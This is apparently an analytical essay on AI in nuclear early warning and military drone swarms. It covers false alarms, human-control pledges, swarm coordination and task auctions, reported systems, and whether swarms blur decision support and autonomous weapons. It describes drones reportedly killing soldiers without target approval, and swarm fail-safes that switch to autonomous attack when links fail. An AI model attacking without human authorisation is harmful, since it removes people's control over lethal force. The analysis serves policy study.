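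The sample is also biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left no one to report it. One of Podvig's lesser-known cases had a more mixed result. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake, and that one put its unit on alert.

These cases also test only whether officers mistake a false alarm for an attack, not whether they would dismiss a real one. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time so far. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews of June 1980 could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first, and Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one.

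### Is advice as consequential as action here?

The timings support that claim. In 1979, officers needed almost six minutes to reject an alarm that was fairly easy to reject. If submarines near the coast had launched missiles, a president might have had no more time than that for the whole decision. A Patriot crew with about a minute to decide fired on a friendly aircraft. A president with five minutes would be in a similar position, with much more at stake.

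An alarm also has effects before it reaches the president. Bomber crews start their engines and command aircraft take off, and the other side may see this and raise its own alert. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction in 1980, a Pentagon official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

But these steps were reversible, and a leader who receives a warning can still wait. The risk of waiting depends on policy. A country that plans to absorb the first strike, as the Soviet Union did, loses little by treating an alarm as unconfirmed, but one that plans to launch before the first explosion has to act on the warning itself. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and nuclear scholar cited by the National Security Archive, thought that American safeguards weakened for this reason in the late 1970s, once launching under attack became part of war planning.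 Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned a response to "reliable data" on a missile launch, although Podvig suspects that actual procedures have changed little.

When policy demands a decision before impact, advice in early warning therefore has nearly the same effect as action, but a leader can still reject a false alarm. If software could launch by itself, every false alarm that met its conditions would start a war. A leader who rejected nine in ten of those alarms would reduce that risk tenfold. Nobody knows what share a leader would reject. Experiments on automation bias suggest that it depends on training and on trust in the system, but no participants faced comparable pressure.

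### Could AI improve warning?

AI might make the leader's position easier. The errors of 1979 and 1983 seem like ones that better software could catch. In 1979 a display contradicted its own sensors, and in 1983 a cloud was lit from an unusual angle. Some of NORAD's corrections after June 1980 were software, including programs that traced each message to confirm that its content had not changed. Faster analysis could also leave more time for the decision. If warning came 15 minutes before impact and software cut the assessment from six minutes to two, the president would have 13 minutes to decide instead of nine.

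The opposite fear is more common in diplomacy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (Deen, 2026) cites a report that lists faster decision-making among AI's main dangers in nuclear command. Both outcomes are possible, because people decide how to use the minutes the software saves. A government could give the president more time to decide, or it could use the time to make launching before impact more practical. In targeting, militaries seem to have used the time they saved to strike more targets, which is some reason to doubt that the president would get the extra minutes.

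Proving that an AI has made false alarms rarer is also difficult. A system that raises a false alarm on average once every 10,000 days would do so about once in 27 years, so a few years without one would be weak evidence of improvement. Engineers can replay old sensor data much faster, but those recordings contain no nuclear attack, and future false alarms may come from conditions they don't include, such as an unusual cloud formation. To test whether the system detects attacks, developers would have to rely on test launches and simulations.

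Greater reliability might also make officers less likely to question an alarm. Podvig lists the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems among the factors that kept false alarms from escalating, because operators expected malfunctions. An officer who had never seen the new system make a mistake would be more inclined to believe it, even though in the example above 91 per cent of alarms are still false after a tenfold cut in false alarms. AI would help most if it gave officers a second judgement based on different data and showed them the sensor readings, because a single verdict, even a more accurate one, would leave them with less to check.

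### Pledges of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). According to DW, this was the two countries' first such statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand the decision to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). He called the principle "a good place to start".

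France and the United Kingdom make a broader promise of human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025) quotes both pledges. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to declare that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

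The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea, voted against it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The United States, France and the United Kingdom had already affirmed human control in their own words, so a vote against the resolution doesn't show that a government wants automatic launch.

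Small differences in wording determine whether these texts cover warning software. The American-Chinese statement covers only "the decision to use", so a country could automate every step from the satellite to the president's screen and still comply. The French-British wording also covers warning software, because a missile warning is clearly critical to "informing" the decision. The resolution does not mention early warning or sensors, but its demand for oversight of command systems arguably extends to the software that supplies them with data.

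The 1983 alarm shows the difference. An algorithm detected the launches and alerted the higher command posts, while the decision to retaliate stayed with the leadership. That arrangement satisfies the American-Chinese statement. It is doubtful under the French-British wording, because the computer sent the warning before anyone had assessed it, although Petrov's judgement followed within minutes. Access to sensor data that the warning computer had not already interpreted helped officers in all three cases, but none of the three texts requires it. The General Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

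## What a drone swarm is and how it coordinates

Like early-warning computers, the drones in a swarm report to people, but they also coordinate with one another, so each drone's actions depend on what the others do.

A group of drones is a swarm if, when one drone crashes or detects something unexpected, another responds by doing something different without instructions from a person or a script written before take-off. A large salvo in which every weapon flies its own route to its own target is not a swarm, because shooting down one of 300 drones doesn't change what the other 299 do.

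Most drone light shows don't qualify as swarms either. Intel's show for the 2018 Winter Olympics set a record with 1,218 drones, but an external computer commanded each one and the drones made no decisions, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) note in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

Separately piloted drones can look like a swarm. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone. No infantry took part. According to CSIS, people controlled the robots remotely, so the operators coordinated with one another.

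### Rival definitions

*Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, defines a swarm more broadly, as three or more drones that carry out a mission cooperatively with little human attention. The drones can follow predefined flight paths, so the definition includes light shows. The analyst Kallenborn's definition is closer to the one used here. He counts drones as one swarm if they have the same objective and autonomously share information that affects their actions, even when they are miles apart.

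Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* uses a different threshold, treating drones as more than a mass launch once they can identify targets themselves and need no continuous steering. Its example is Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian bombers. Developers had trained the drones' software on images of the aircraft, and each drone struck when its camera view matched the stored target. Ukraine's security service claims the attack hit 41 aircraft, while conservative counts put the number of bombers destroyed at a dozen or more.

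A drone can match a bomber to a stored image without any information about other drones. This is onboard autonomy, but it doesn't prevent two drones from diving on the same aircraft. Suppose ten drones each choose at random among ten identical targets, and every drone hits the target it chooses. On average, they hit 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, different targets. If they divide the targets among themselves, they hit all ten.

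Experts also disagree about how many drones make a swarm and how sophisticated each can be. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite some who accept two drones as a swarm and others who require at least 40. Some experts reserve the word for simple machines whose interactions produce complex behaviour, and call a group of capable machines with a shared plan a "team". The manager of CODE, a Pentagon research programme often described as a swarm project, rejects the label for this reason. *Towards applied swarm robotics* argues that narrow definitions have limited what researchers in the field try to do. The difference between a team and a swarm matters little for the use of force, because in both, losing one machine can change what another attacks.

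One weakness of the definition used here is that even drones that only steer around each other depend on one another a little. It therefore helps to distinguish coordinating movement, which keeps drones apart or in formation, from coordinating tasks, which determines which drone searches, relays messages or attacks, and what it attacks.

### Central control, leaders and distributed control

Under central control, one controller, either a drone in the group or a computer on the ground, receives the operator's command and gives each drone its own instructions. The drones form a swarm if a ground computer gives drone B new orders because drone A has crashed, since B's behaviour then depends on A's. They don't form a swarm if the computer only plays back a fixed show. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say that if people do the controller's work, the group is arguably no longer a swarm.

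Losing the controller can cripple the whole group. Designers can reduce this risk with a succession rule, such as having the surviving drone with the lowest tail number take over, but this works only if that drone has the necessary equipment.

In a leader-follower swarm, the operator commands one or more leader drones, which direct the rest. Followers may keep their positions relative to the leader, or the leader may assign each of them a task. A swarm with several leaders tolerates broken radio links better than one with a single controller, but orders take longer to reach every drone as the swarm grows.

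In a fully distributed swarm, the operator sends one command to the group, and each drone works out its own part. The loss of any one drone cannot stop the swarm, but the swarm's actions are harder to predict.

Flocking is the textbook example of distributed control. Each drone follows three local rules:

- move away from neighbours that are too close
- match the speed and direction of nearby drones
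- move towards the average position of those drones

When one drone turns to avoid a hill, its neighbours turn too, and then theirs, so the flock bends around the hill although no drone tracks the whole group. These rules keep the group together but don't assign tasks, so a swarm needs another procedure for that. Swarms are hard to predict because their behaviour arises from these interactions between drones. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, even a designer who knows every rule each drone follows can find it very difficult to foresee what the group will do.

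The two researchers rank the types of control by predictability, resilience, speed, technical sophistication and how easily an operator can intervene. No type ranks best on all five. Central control is fairly predictable but fragile, and distributed control is the reverse. The rankings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Real swarms are likely to mix the types. For instance, a swarm might follow a leader's route while its members agree among themselves on what their sensors have detected.

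People still set the goal and the limits under all these arrangements, though they may have to accept less detailed plans. In a 2016 American test, combat aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones that worked out their own flight paths in flight. Planners had asked for a flight plan for each drone but had to accept a "box" of airspace instead.

Most coordination requires communication. If every drone in a group of *n* exchanges messages directly with every other drone, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or 3 links for three drones, 300 for 25 and 44,850 for 300. Kallenborn considers the capacity to manage these exchanges the main limit on swarm size. Drones that communicate only with their nearest neighbours need far fewer links, but updates then take longer to cross the group, and two drones may meanwhile act on different information.

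Drones can also coordinate without sending messages, by watching one another as fish in a school do. This avoids radio jamming, but smoke, darkness or a hill can keep the drones from seeing one another.

### Sharing out tasks by bidding

Task allocation is the process of assigning a swarm's tasks to its drones. One common method is an auction, where each drone bids the time or other resources it would need for a task, and the lowest bidder takes it. Suppose drones A, B and C have two areas to search, each area needs one drone, and the bids are in minutes of flight.

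| Drone | Cost of task 1 | Cost of task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

There are six ways to assign the two tasks to different drones:

| Plan | Total cost | Possible without A? |
|---|---|---|
| A to 1, B to 2 | 6 | No |
| A to 1, C to 2 | 8 | No |
| B to 1, A to 2 | 8 | No |
| B to 1, C to 2 | 9 | Yes |
| C to 1, B to 2 | 10 | Yes |
| C to 1, A to 2 | 11 | No |

The plan with the lowest total, 6, sends A to task 1 and B to task 2 and leaves C in reserve. An auction produces the same assignment. A wins task 1 with a bid of 2, and B then wins task 2 with a bid of 4. The swarm doesn't need a leader for this, as long as every drone receives the bids and applies the same rule.

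If A crashes, the remaining plan with the lowest total cost, 9, sends B to task 1 and C to task 2. B therefore switches from task 2 to task 1, though no person told it to and its own costs have not changed. If the tasks were attacks, B would strike a different target, making it harder to say whether anyone chose that target for it.

B's switch saves only one minute, because leaving B on task 2 and sending C to task 1 takes 10 minutes in total. Whether B switches depends on the auction's rules. If the swarm auctions only the vacant task, C takes task 1 and B keeps task 2. The same happens if the swarm reopens both tasks but auctions task 2 first, because B wins it with a bid of 4. A simple auction therefore doesn't always find the plan that takes the least time. A slightly slower plan that keeps B on task 2 may still be preferable, because an operator who last heard that B was heading for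 area 2 would still be right.

When signals are jammed, B and C can't tell whether A has crashed or only lost radio contact. If A is still flying, it continues to task 1 and B goes there too. In a search, this wastes a few minutes. In an attack, B might arrive after A has destroyed the target and people have come to help the wounded.

The swarm also minimises only the quantities its designers chose. If they chose only flight time, it rates an empty field and a crowded street at the same distance as equally good places to send a drone. Maven's ranking of strike options raises the same concern, except that an officer sees the list before anyone acts on it.

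### Reported systems

The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist in 2026, describes every system in the table except the last. It uses the term "swarm" more broadly than the definition here allows, and some of its information comes from the systems' manufacturers.

| System | Reported coordination | Swarm, as defined here? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
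| Brimstone missiles (UK) | Each missile takes the next target in order of priority | Doubtful | In service for more than 20 years |
| Israeli drones in Gaza, 2021 | Unclear | Unknown | Used in combat |
| V2U (Russia) | Drones recognise one another by wing colour | Yes, with dependence running down a chain | Reportedly fielded in 2025 |
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Drones communicate by radio while they wait over an area | Yes for movement, unclear for tasks | In use |
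| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Two bombers attack a target that an operator finds with a scout | Probably | In use on a small scale, tested with up to 25 drones |
| Nemyx (US) | A drone takes over the target of one that is lost | Yes | Demonstrated, possibly in use in Ukraine |
| Ten drones near Bakhmut | None described | Unproven | One reported test in 2024 |

#### Brimstone and V2U

Brimstone is an anti-tank missile that crews can fire in salvoes. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. If the crew fixes this order before launch, the missiles do not react to one another, so the salvo is not a swarm. It would be one if, for example, the second missile switched to the top target after detecting that the first had missed.

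A fixed target order can also fail. If smoke hides the first target from the second missile, that missile may count the second target as the first and attack the third, leaving the second untouched. Wood and colleagues list Brimstone among existing weapons that make the final choice of target within limits set by people, so it can be an autonomous weapon system (AWS) without being a swarm.

The Russian V2U also assigns targets in order, but its drones react to one another. Each has wings of a different colour. A red drone might attack the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. The drones need no radio to do this, which is consistent with a report in Salon that V2Us recovered by Ukrainians in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator was controlling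 them.

The dependence runs in only one direction, since the red drone can ignore the others. Requiring mutual dependence would exclude the V2U and any group whose followers only maintain their distance from a leader. It makes more sense to count these groups as swarms, because one drone's failure or error can still change what the others do. A V2U that loses sight of the drone ahead, for example, may move out of turn and take its followers with it, whereas a mistake by one of several independent weapons would affect only that weapon.

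#### Gaza, Pasika and Swarmer

The Straits Times calls Israel's operation in Gaza in 2021 the first use of a drone swarm in combat. The drones tracked down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, but it is unclear how the drones communicated. They were a swarm if one drone's sighting automatically redirected another, but separately controlled drones if they sent video to a command post where people redirected them.

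Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, handles an FPV drone's communications, navigation and route planning. The drones find their own way to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until instructed to strike targets that the operator has identified and chosen. The coordination described is therefore about movement.

A soldier in Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Samosud says Pasika has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop. A user's testimony is better evidence than an advertisement, but the benefit may come mostly from having many drones already overhead, which separately piloted drones could also provide with enough pilots.

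Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first combat success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers under a single operator. The operator used the scout to find a target, and the bombers attacked it automatically. The bombers clearly depended on the scout, but the account doesn't specify whether they also depended on each other, for instance whether one would hold back if the other had already destroyed the target. The company says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones, but the size of a swarm is little evidence of coordination without details of how the drones divided the work.

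#### Nemyx

Nemyx, made by the American company Auterion, most closely resembles the allocation example. Lorenz Meier, who runs the company, says its drones communicate to attack targets in order of priority, and that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. The operator only selects the target. Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of the onboard computers that Nemyx runs on, but The Straits Times says only that the swarming function "may already be in use" there.

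In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video from its Swarm Forge programme, in which several FPV drones running Nemyx hit targets in quick succession. Well-timed strikes by separately piloted drones would look much the same. Viewers could judge the coordination better if the testers removed one drone mid-flight and showed another taking its target.

### The ten drones near Bakhmut

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test in which Ukrainian forces reportedly switched a drone swarm to a "Terminator mode", and the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and became public on 10 June 2026.

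*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) calls the drones "a swarm of ten machines" and says they killed at least two combatants. It cites New Scientist and Ars Technica, which both described the drones as fully autonomous. Ars Technica called the event a one-time test.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, is the source for how the drones chose their targets. He said that AI identified the targets, and said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". As a drone maker, he has a commercial interest in a reputation for advanced weapons. Small Wars Journal says the event would be the first publicly reported case of its kind "if confirmed".

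Even if the maker's account is accurate, it doesn't show that the drones coordinated. The account would fit equally well if ten drones each searched the area alone and attacked whatever matched their target profile. The reported deaths don't show coordination either, since ten independent attacks could kill two or more people as easily as a coordinated one. McAuliffe's doubt about whether the drones were preprogrammed also remains.

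Records of messages between the drones, or of one drone changing course after another had struck, would be evidence of a swarm. Without them, the public accounts support at most the claim that Ukraine reportedly launched ten drones together and that some of them killed soldiers without anyone approving the targets. That would be grave whether or not the drones were a swarm, because they would have attacked people autonomously.

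### What exists late in 2026

The idea of a military swarm is much older than the equipment. *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (Scharre, 2014) argued that cooperating robots would bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to the battlefield, and that many countries would be able to obtain the technology. Governments have since been too optimistic about when swarms would be ready. In February 2019 the British defence secretary said the United Kingdom would field swarming drones by the end of the year, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that no military swarm was yet operational.

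Ukraine has come closer to meeting its own goal. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, announced that a dozen companies were working on swarms and that the first should enter service that year. CSIS had found only small-scale experiments at the end of 2024. By spring 2026 several Ukrainian suppliers were deploying swarming systems on a small scale, according to The Straits Times. In the two best-described systems, Pasika and Swarmer's group of three, an operator chooses the target.

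Larger swarms are either still in testing or only claimed to exist. Some Ukrainian analysts thought in 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mainly because the mesh networks through which drones share data are hard to scale up. In September 2026, McAuliffe still described swarms whose drones hunt together and adapt to one another's messages as the next step.

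CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* seems more optimistic, since it says both Ukraine and Russia have fielded the software layer that links platforms. But drones linked by software are not necessarily a swarm, because the software may only connect them to a command post where people direct them.

Reports of very large attacks deserve similar caution. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. A single swarm of 300 would be 12 times the size of the largest that Swarmer says it has tested. The drones were more likely flown by many pilots, or in many small groups working side by side.

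The number of drones in a swarm is a poor measure of progress, as American programmes show. The 103 Perdix drones flew only a surveillance test, while Swarm Forge demonstrated only several drones, but they hit targets. OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, envisioned infantry units using upwards of 250 robots, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Drone Swarms*. Scientific American reports American tests in New Mexico of drones that gather data on the defenders, share it and adjust to it. The magazine considers this far more lethal than recognising targets alone.

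Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe Chinese demonstrations and company claims from 2017 to 2019. In 2017, a company flew 1,108 drones in a light show and claimed that the drones could repair themselves and think independently. A state media video from May 2018 showed 56 uncrewed boats coordinating their movement to avoid obstacles and form shapes. In May 2019, the drone company Zhuhai Ziyan said that its armed helicopter drones could carry out coordinated strikes. This claim is about coordinating tasks as well as movement, but it comes from the seller. None of these examples establishes what Chinese forces can field in 2026.

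## Do swarms break the two-part division?

In Swarmer's group of three, an operator found a target through the scout drone, and two bombers then attacked it automatically. The group informed a person and also carried out the attack, so it isn't obvious whether it belongs with Gospel or with the Harpy. In a larger swarm, software would share out targets among many drones while it kept the operator's map up to date. The argument that such a swarm breaks the division has four steps:

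1. To sort systems into autonomous weapons and decision support, one has to find a point at which advice ends and action begins.
2. In a swarm, many machines share the work of detecting, ranking and assigning targets, and they repeat it as conditions change.
3. The same computation updates the operator's display and directs the drones.
4. So one system can be advisory and autonomous at the same moment.

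Patriot could also change class, but only when someone switched its mode, so it had one class at any given time. The conclusion about swarms is stronger because, at times, neither class may describe the whole system.

The first step follows from the definitions of the two classes. But Blanchard and Bruun describe the decision to use force as a series of interdependent decisions by many people, so the point where advice ends is easier to find for a single attack than for a whole system. For a single attack, one can ask what a person last had to do before the weapon struck.

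The second step is nearly true by definition. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate *command* (the orders people give), *control* (the algorithms that distribute tasks) and *coordination* (how the drones carry out those tasks together), and only command involves a person. Once a commander has deployed a swarm, they write, it arguably exercises tactical control over its own elements, meaning it directs their local movements in detail, as officers do in an ordinary unit. The third step, about a shared computation, is the least secure, and following one target through a swarm helps in judging it.

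### One detection, step by step

Suppose two scouts and three armed drones, A, B and C, are searching farmland for rocket launchers. The software adds an object to the target list if the object's score reaches 0.85.

| Step | What happens | Advice or execution? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | One scout films a vehicle beside a barn, and its classifier scores it 0.7 for "launcher" | Neither yet |
| Second look | The software sends the other scout to the far side of the barn, where the score is 0.8 | Execution of a search, without force |
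| Ranking | The network merges the scores into 0.90 and ranks the vehicle first of four objects | Both |
| Display | The operator sees a single map, with the launcher at the top of a list | Advice |
| Assignment | B, the nearest drone with a suitable warhead, wins the auction and flies towards the barn | Execution of a movement, without force |
| Release | The operator approves the attack, or the software goes ahead without approval | Depends on the arrangement |
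| Attack | B dives on the vehicle | Execution |
| Assessment | A scout films the result, and the network ranks the remaining objects again | Both |

The merged score comes from multiplying odds. A score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, and 0.8 means 4 to 1. Their product is 28 to 3, or a score of about 0.90. This is correct only if the scores are true probabilities, launchers and other vehicles are equally common among the objects the scouts report, and the scouts' errors are independent. Two scouts with the same classifier could easily make the same error, such as mistaking a combine harvester with a long unloading pipe for a launcher.

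The ranking is used for both advice and execution. The same list goes to the operator's screen and to the auction that sends drone B to the barn. If the software has mistaken a harvester for a launcher, that error appears on the screen and also affects where the drone is sent.

The drones' movements before approval also affect the advice the operator gets. Blanchard and Bruun point out that software which prioritises targets influences which ones its user sees. In a swarm this influence is partly physical, because the scouts fly towards highly ranked objects and may not film others. If the display ranks options by time to strike, as in the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, an attack by B also moves up the list as B flies towards the barn. The operator may then see that option at the top partly because the software has already begun to prepare it.

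Some swarms use separate computations to coordinate the drones and to inform the operator. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) distinguishes decentralised swarms that coordinate by consensus, such as a vote or an auction, from those where coordination emerges because each drone responds to its neighbours. In an auction, the drones bid on a common list of tasks, which can also be shown on the operator's screen. With emergent coordination, there may be no list for the whole swarm, in which case a separate program has to assemble the operator's picture from the drones' reports.

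The third step of the argument is false for a swarm of that kind, although the operator's picture and the drones still rely on the same detections. The operator may be worse off than with an auction, because the picture can show the ground accurately but still be wrong about what the drones will do next.

### Three ways of giving permission

The release step determines the class of the attack. The table compares three arrangements for it.

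| Arrangement | What the person chooses | What the software chooses | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drones wait for a named target | One particular object | Which drone attacks it, and by what route | Decision support, with onboard autonomy in carrying out the attack |
| The operator approves a group of targets | A list of particular objects, or a description of them | Which of them to attack, in what order and with which drones | Decision support if the list is closed and the operator examined each object, otherwise an AWS |
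| The operator approves only an area | A zone, a target profile and a time limit | Every particular target | AWS |

#### A named target

In Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's example of this arrangement, a person chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm selects which drone to send according to criteria such as distance and payload. Like a drone that locks on to a target its operator chose, such a swarm is not an AWS under the ICRC's definition.

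The choice of drone doesn't change which object the swarm attacks, but it can change who else is harmed. If B carries a small warhead and C a large one, an operator who approved the strike expecting B might not have approved it with C. A designer can address this by having the operator approve a maximum warhead size along with the target.

#### A group of targets

Suppose a swarm has three warheads and its operator approves all five vehicles in a column. The operator has accepted an attack on any three of them. If the operator looked at each vehicle and the software can't add others, a person has chosen every object that the swarm might attack. If the operator approved "the vehicles in that column" without looking at each one, the software decides which vehicles fit the description, and the swarm is an AWS.

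A closed list may not stay closed, because the software can lose track of the vehicles on it. If the list has five vehicles, and the software has an independent 90 per cent chance of following each one without a break until the attack, it has only a 59 per cent chance of following all five. When a truck disappears under trees and a truck comes out on the other side, the software has to decide whether it is the same one. If it does so by comparing the truck with a general description, it is selecting a target much as an AWS does.

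#### An area

An operator who approves only an area chooses no particular target, so the swarm is an AWS, even if the operator can stop an attack. People still direct such a swarm in a broad sense. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, says swarms don't operate without instructions and ultimately act at the direction of human decision makers. People direct the Harpy in the same broad sense, because its crew decides where to launch it.

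### How a swarm changes class during a mission

A lost radio link is the most likely reason for a weapon to switch from operator control to autonomy. Wood and colleagues describe weapons like Brimstone, which always make the final choice of target themselves, and others whose autonomy is a fail-safe that takes over only if the operator loses contact. They say that weapons with this fail-safe will often not be "properly" autonomous in use, though they keep the capability.

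A swarm could have a fail-safe too, and its class after losing the link would depend on the rule its designers or commander had chosen. If the drones fly home, they attack nothing. If they finish only the attacks that the operator has already approved, the swarm's class stays the same. But if they search the area and attack anything that fits the target profile, the swarm becomes an AWS, although nobody gives an order at that moment. Since people choose the rule before launch, a reviewer can check by then whether this could happen.

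A swarm can also change class while the radio works perfectly. An operator who receives 40 requests in a few minutes may start approving them in batches, and so approve a group rather than individually named targets. A setting that counted ten seconds of silence as consent would go further, because the drones would no longer need the operator to do anything. The swarm would then be an AWS with a veto, even if the screen still displayed "approve".

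The fail-safe also complicates the ICRC's view that an attack by an AWS begins at activation, because the ICRC equates activation with the point where the system no longer needs a person. With a fail-safe, that point can come after a person launches the swarm, perhaps 20 minutes later, when the link fails. Nobody can make a fresh judgement after the link fails, so on the ICRC's reasoning the commander would have to judge all the possible attacks before launch.

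Jamming may also cut off only part of a swarm. Suppose the scouts and A are in contact with the operator and waiting for named targets, while B and C are behind a hill, searching the area under the fail-safe. The swarm is giving advice on one side of the hill and attacking autonomously on the other. This seems the best case for concluding that one system can be advisory and autonomous at the same time, and it doesn't depend on a shared computation.

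### "A swarm that attacks without approval is simply an AWS"

According to this objection, the advice a swarm gives does not affect how it should be classified. The swarm is an autonomous weapon system (AWS) because B and C can choose and attack targets by themselves behind the hill. Similarly, a Harpy that sent video to its crew would still be an AWS.

Wood and colleagues discuss swarms under autonomous targeting and engagement, separately from decision support. They say that swarms raise all the problems of individual AI-enabled autonomous weapons, as well as some of their own. An armed drone may behave unexpectedly when it loses contact with the swarm or its leader. The swarm's "reasoning" may also be so alien that people can't oversee the swarm while it operates, and have difficulty working out afterwards what to change.

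The objection is right about each attack, because B either needed a person's approval before it dived on the vehicle or didn't. The conclusion of the four-step argument is therefore true of a swarm but not of any single attack by it. A reviewer who classifies systems by their most autonomous available mode could also classify a swarm without difficulty, and would review one that can search an area for targets as an AWS.

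But this classification could lead a reviewer to overlook the operator's dependence on the swarm's advice. Wood and colleagues think that people may be less likely to hand over their decisions to software with autonomous weapons than with decision support. That is plausible for the Harpy, whose crew has no decisions to make after launch, but less so for a swarm whose operator relies on the swarm's own map to decide whether to stop an attack. If the classifier mistakes a harvester for a launcher, the same error sends B to the barn and puts a launcher on the operator's map, so the attack looks correct. The swarm therefore needs limits on targets, area and time, as an AWS does, and its operator needs information from a source other than the swarm, as the user of an AI-DSS does.

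The objection also doesn't cover unarmed swarms. Verbruggen includes them in her study because a swarm that only gathers intelligence can still supply information that leads to a deadly attack. Such a swarm is not a weapon, and it belongs with decision support if it uses AI and informs decisions about force.

### "Networks of sensors and weapons raise the same problem"

Armies already connect sensors, computers and weapons that are far apart. If Maven could cue an artillery battery automatically, its target ranking would both inform an officer and direct a weapon.

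Existing definitions also allow a whole network to count as one weapon system. Lundgren and Wood quote NATO's glossary, which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with all the related equipment, personnel and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. Under a broad reading, that could include a radar, a command post and the people in it.

This objection is mostly right. Verbruggen describes a swarm as a type of configuration rather than a type of system, and says that it can contain crewed aircraft or fixed sensors. If one battery automatically took over the targets of another that was lost, the two would depend on each other as the drones in a swarm do. The problem comes from machines automatically adjusting to each other, whether or not they are small drones.

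In existing networks, a person often handles the output of one machine before it reaches the next, as Titan's analyst does. Each of these handovers is a place to look for the point where advice ends. The drones in a swarm have no people between them, and adding people would slow the swarm down. An army that removed the people from another kind of network to save time would create the same problem.

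### "Classifying each function removes the puzzle"

Lundgren and Wood describe autonomy by function, using a common military breakdown of an attack into finding, fixing (establishing the target's exact position), tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. In the farmland example, the swarm finds, fixes and tracks the vehicle by itself under all three arrangements. The arrangements differ in who does the targeting. The person does it when the target is named, the person and the software share it when the target is a group, and the software does it within an area.

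A system can track autonomously and only advise on targeting, just as a car can brake by itself but only suggest a route. Describing a system by function also shows which kinds of autonomy deserve most attention. Lundgren and Wood consider it much less problematic for software to track a target that a person has identified than for software to find a target and pass it to a person for tracking.

Lundgren and Wood's qualifiers include "swarmed". They think a definition should mention swarming where it matters, because it raises distinct ethical, legal, technical and operational concerns, though they don't explain what these are. A "swarmed" autonomous weapon system must also meet the base definition, so the label would not cover a swarm designed never to attack without a named target. But they also offer a broader base definition of autonomous systems, which need not be weapons, and the same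 qualifier could be added to it to describe a swarm of unarmed scouts.

The papers by Wood and colleagues and by Lundgren and Wood are therefore compatible. Both treat an armed, autonomous swarm as a kind of AWS with extra problems. The scheme of qualifiers has the advantage that it can also describe a swarm's advisory functions.

Classifying by function is the best of the three objections, and it resolves most of the puzzle. It gives a clear answer even for the swarm divided by the hill, as long as we describe particular drones at particular times. At two o'clock, for example, drone A waits for the operator to choose a target, while drone C chooses its own. Blanchard and Bruun similarly propose that policy debate could follow how tasks move between people and machines during the targeting cycle.

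The ranking still belongs to two functions, so a reviewer has to test it twice. The operator must be able to challenge it as advice, and it must be reliable enough as an instruction for the drones to attack on when nobody challenges it. The ranking can serve both functions without contradiction.

The division therefore still works for classifying attacks and functions, but not for giving a whole swarm one permanent label. Patriot had already made such labels doubtful. But swarms are harder to classify than other systems that combine advice and action, because a swarm can reassign its drones after a person has approved an attack, and because the group can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single drone.

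### Reassignment after approval

A swarm that reassigns its drones can fall between a person choosing a particular target and a person choosing only a type of target, because the person makes a specific decision and the software then changes part of it.

The mildest change is to send a different drone to the same target. Suppose the operator approves an attack on the launcher by drone B, which will arrive in four minutes. B crashes, and drone C takes over but needs ten minutes. A person still chose the target, so target selection has not become autonomous. But the strike now comes six minutes later than the operator expected when approving it, and farm workers may have come back to the barn by then.

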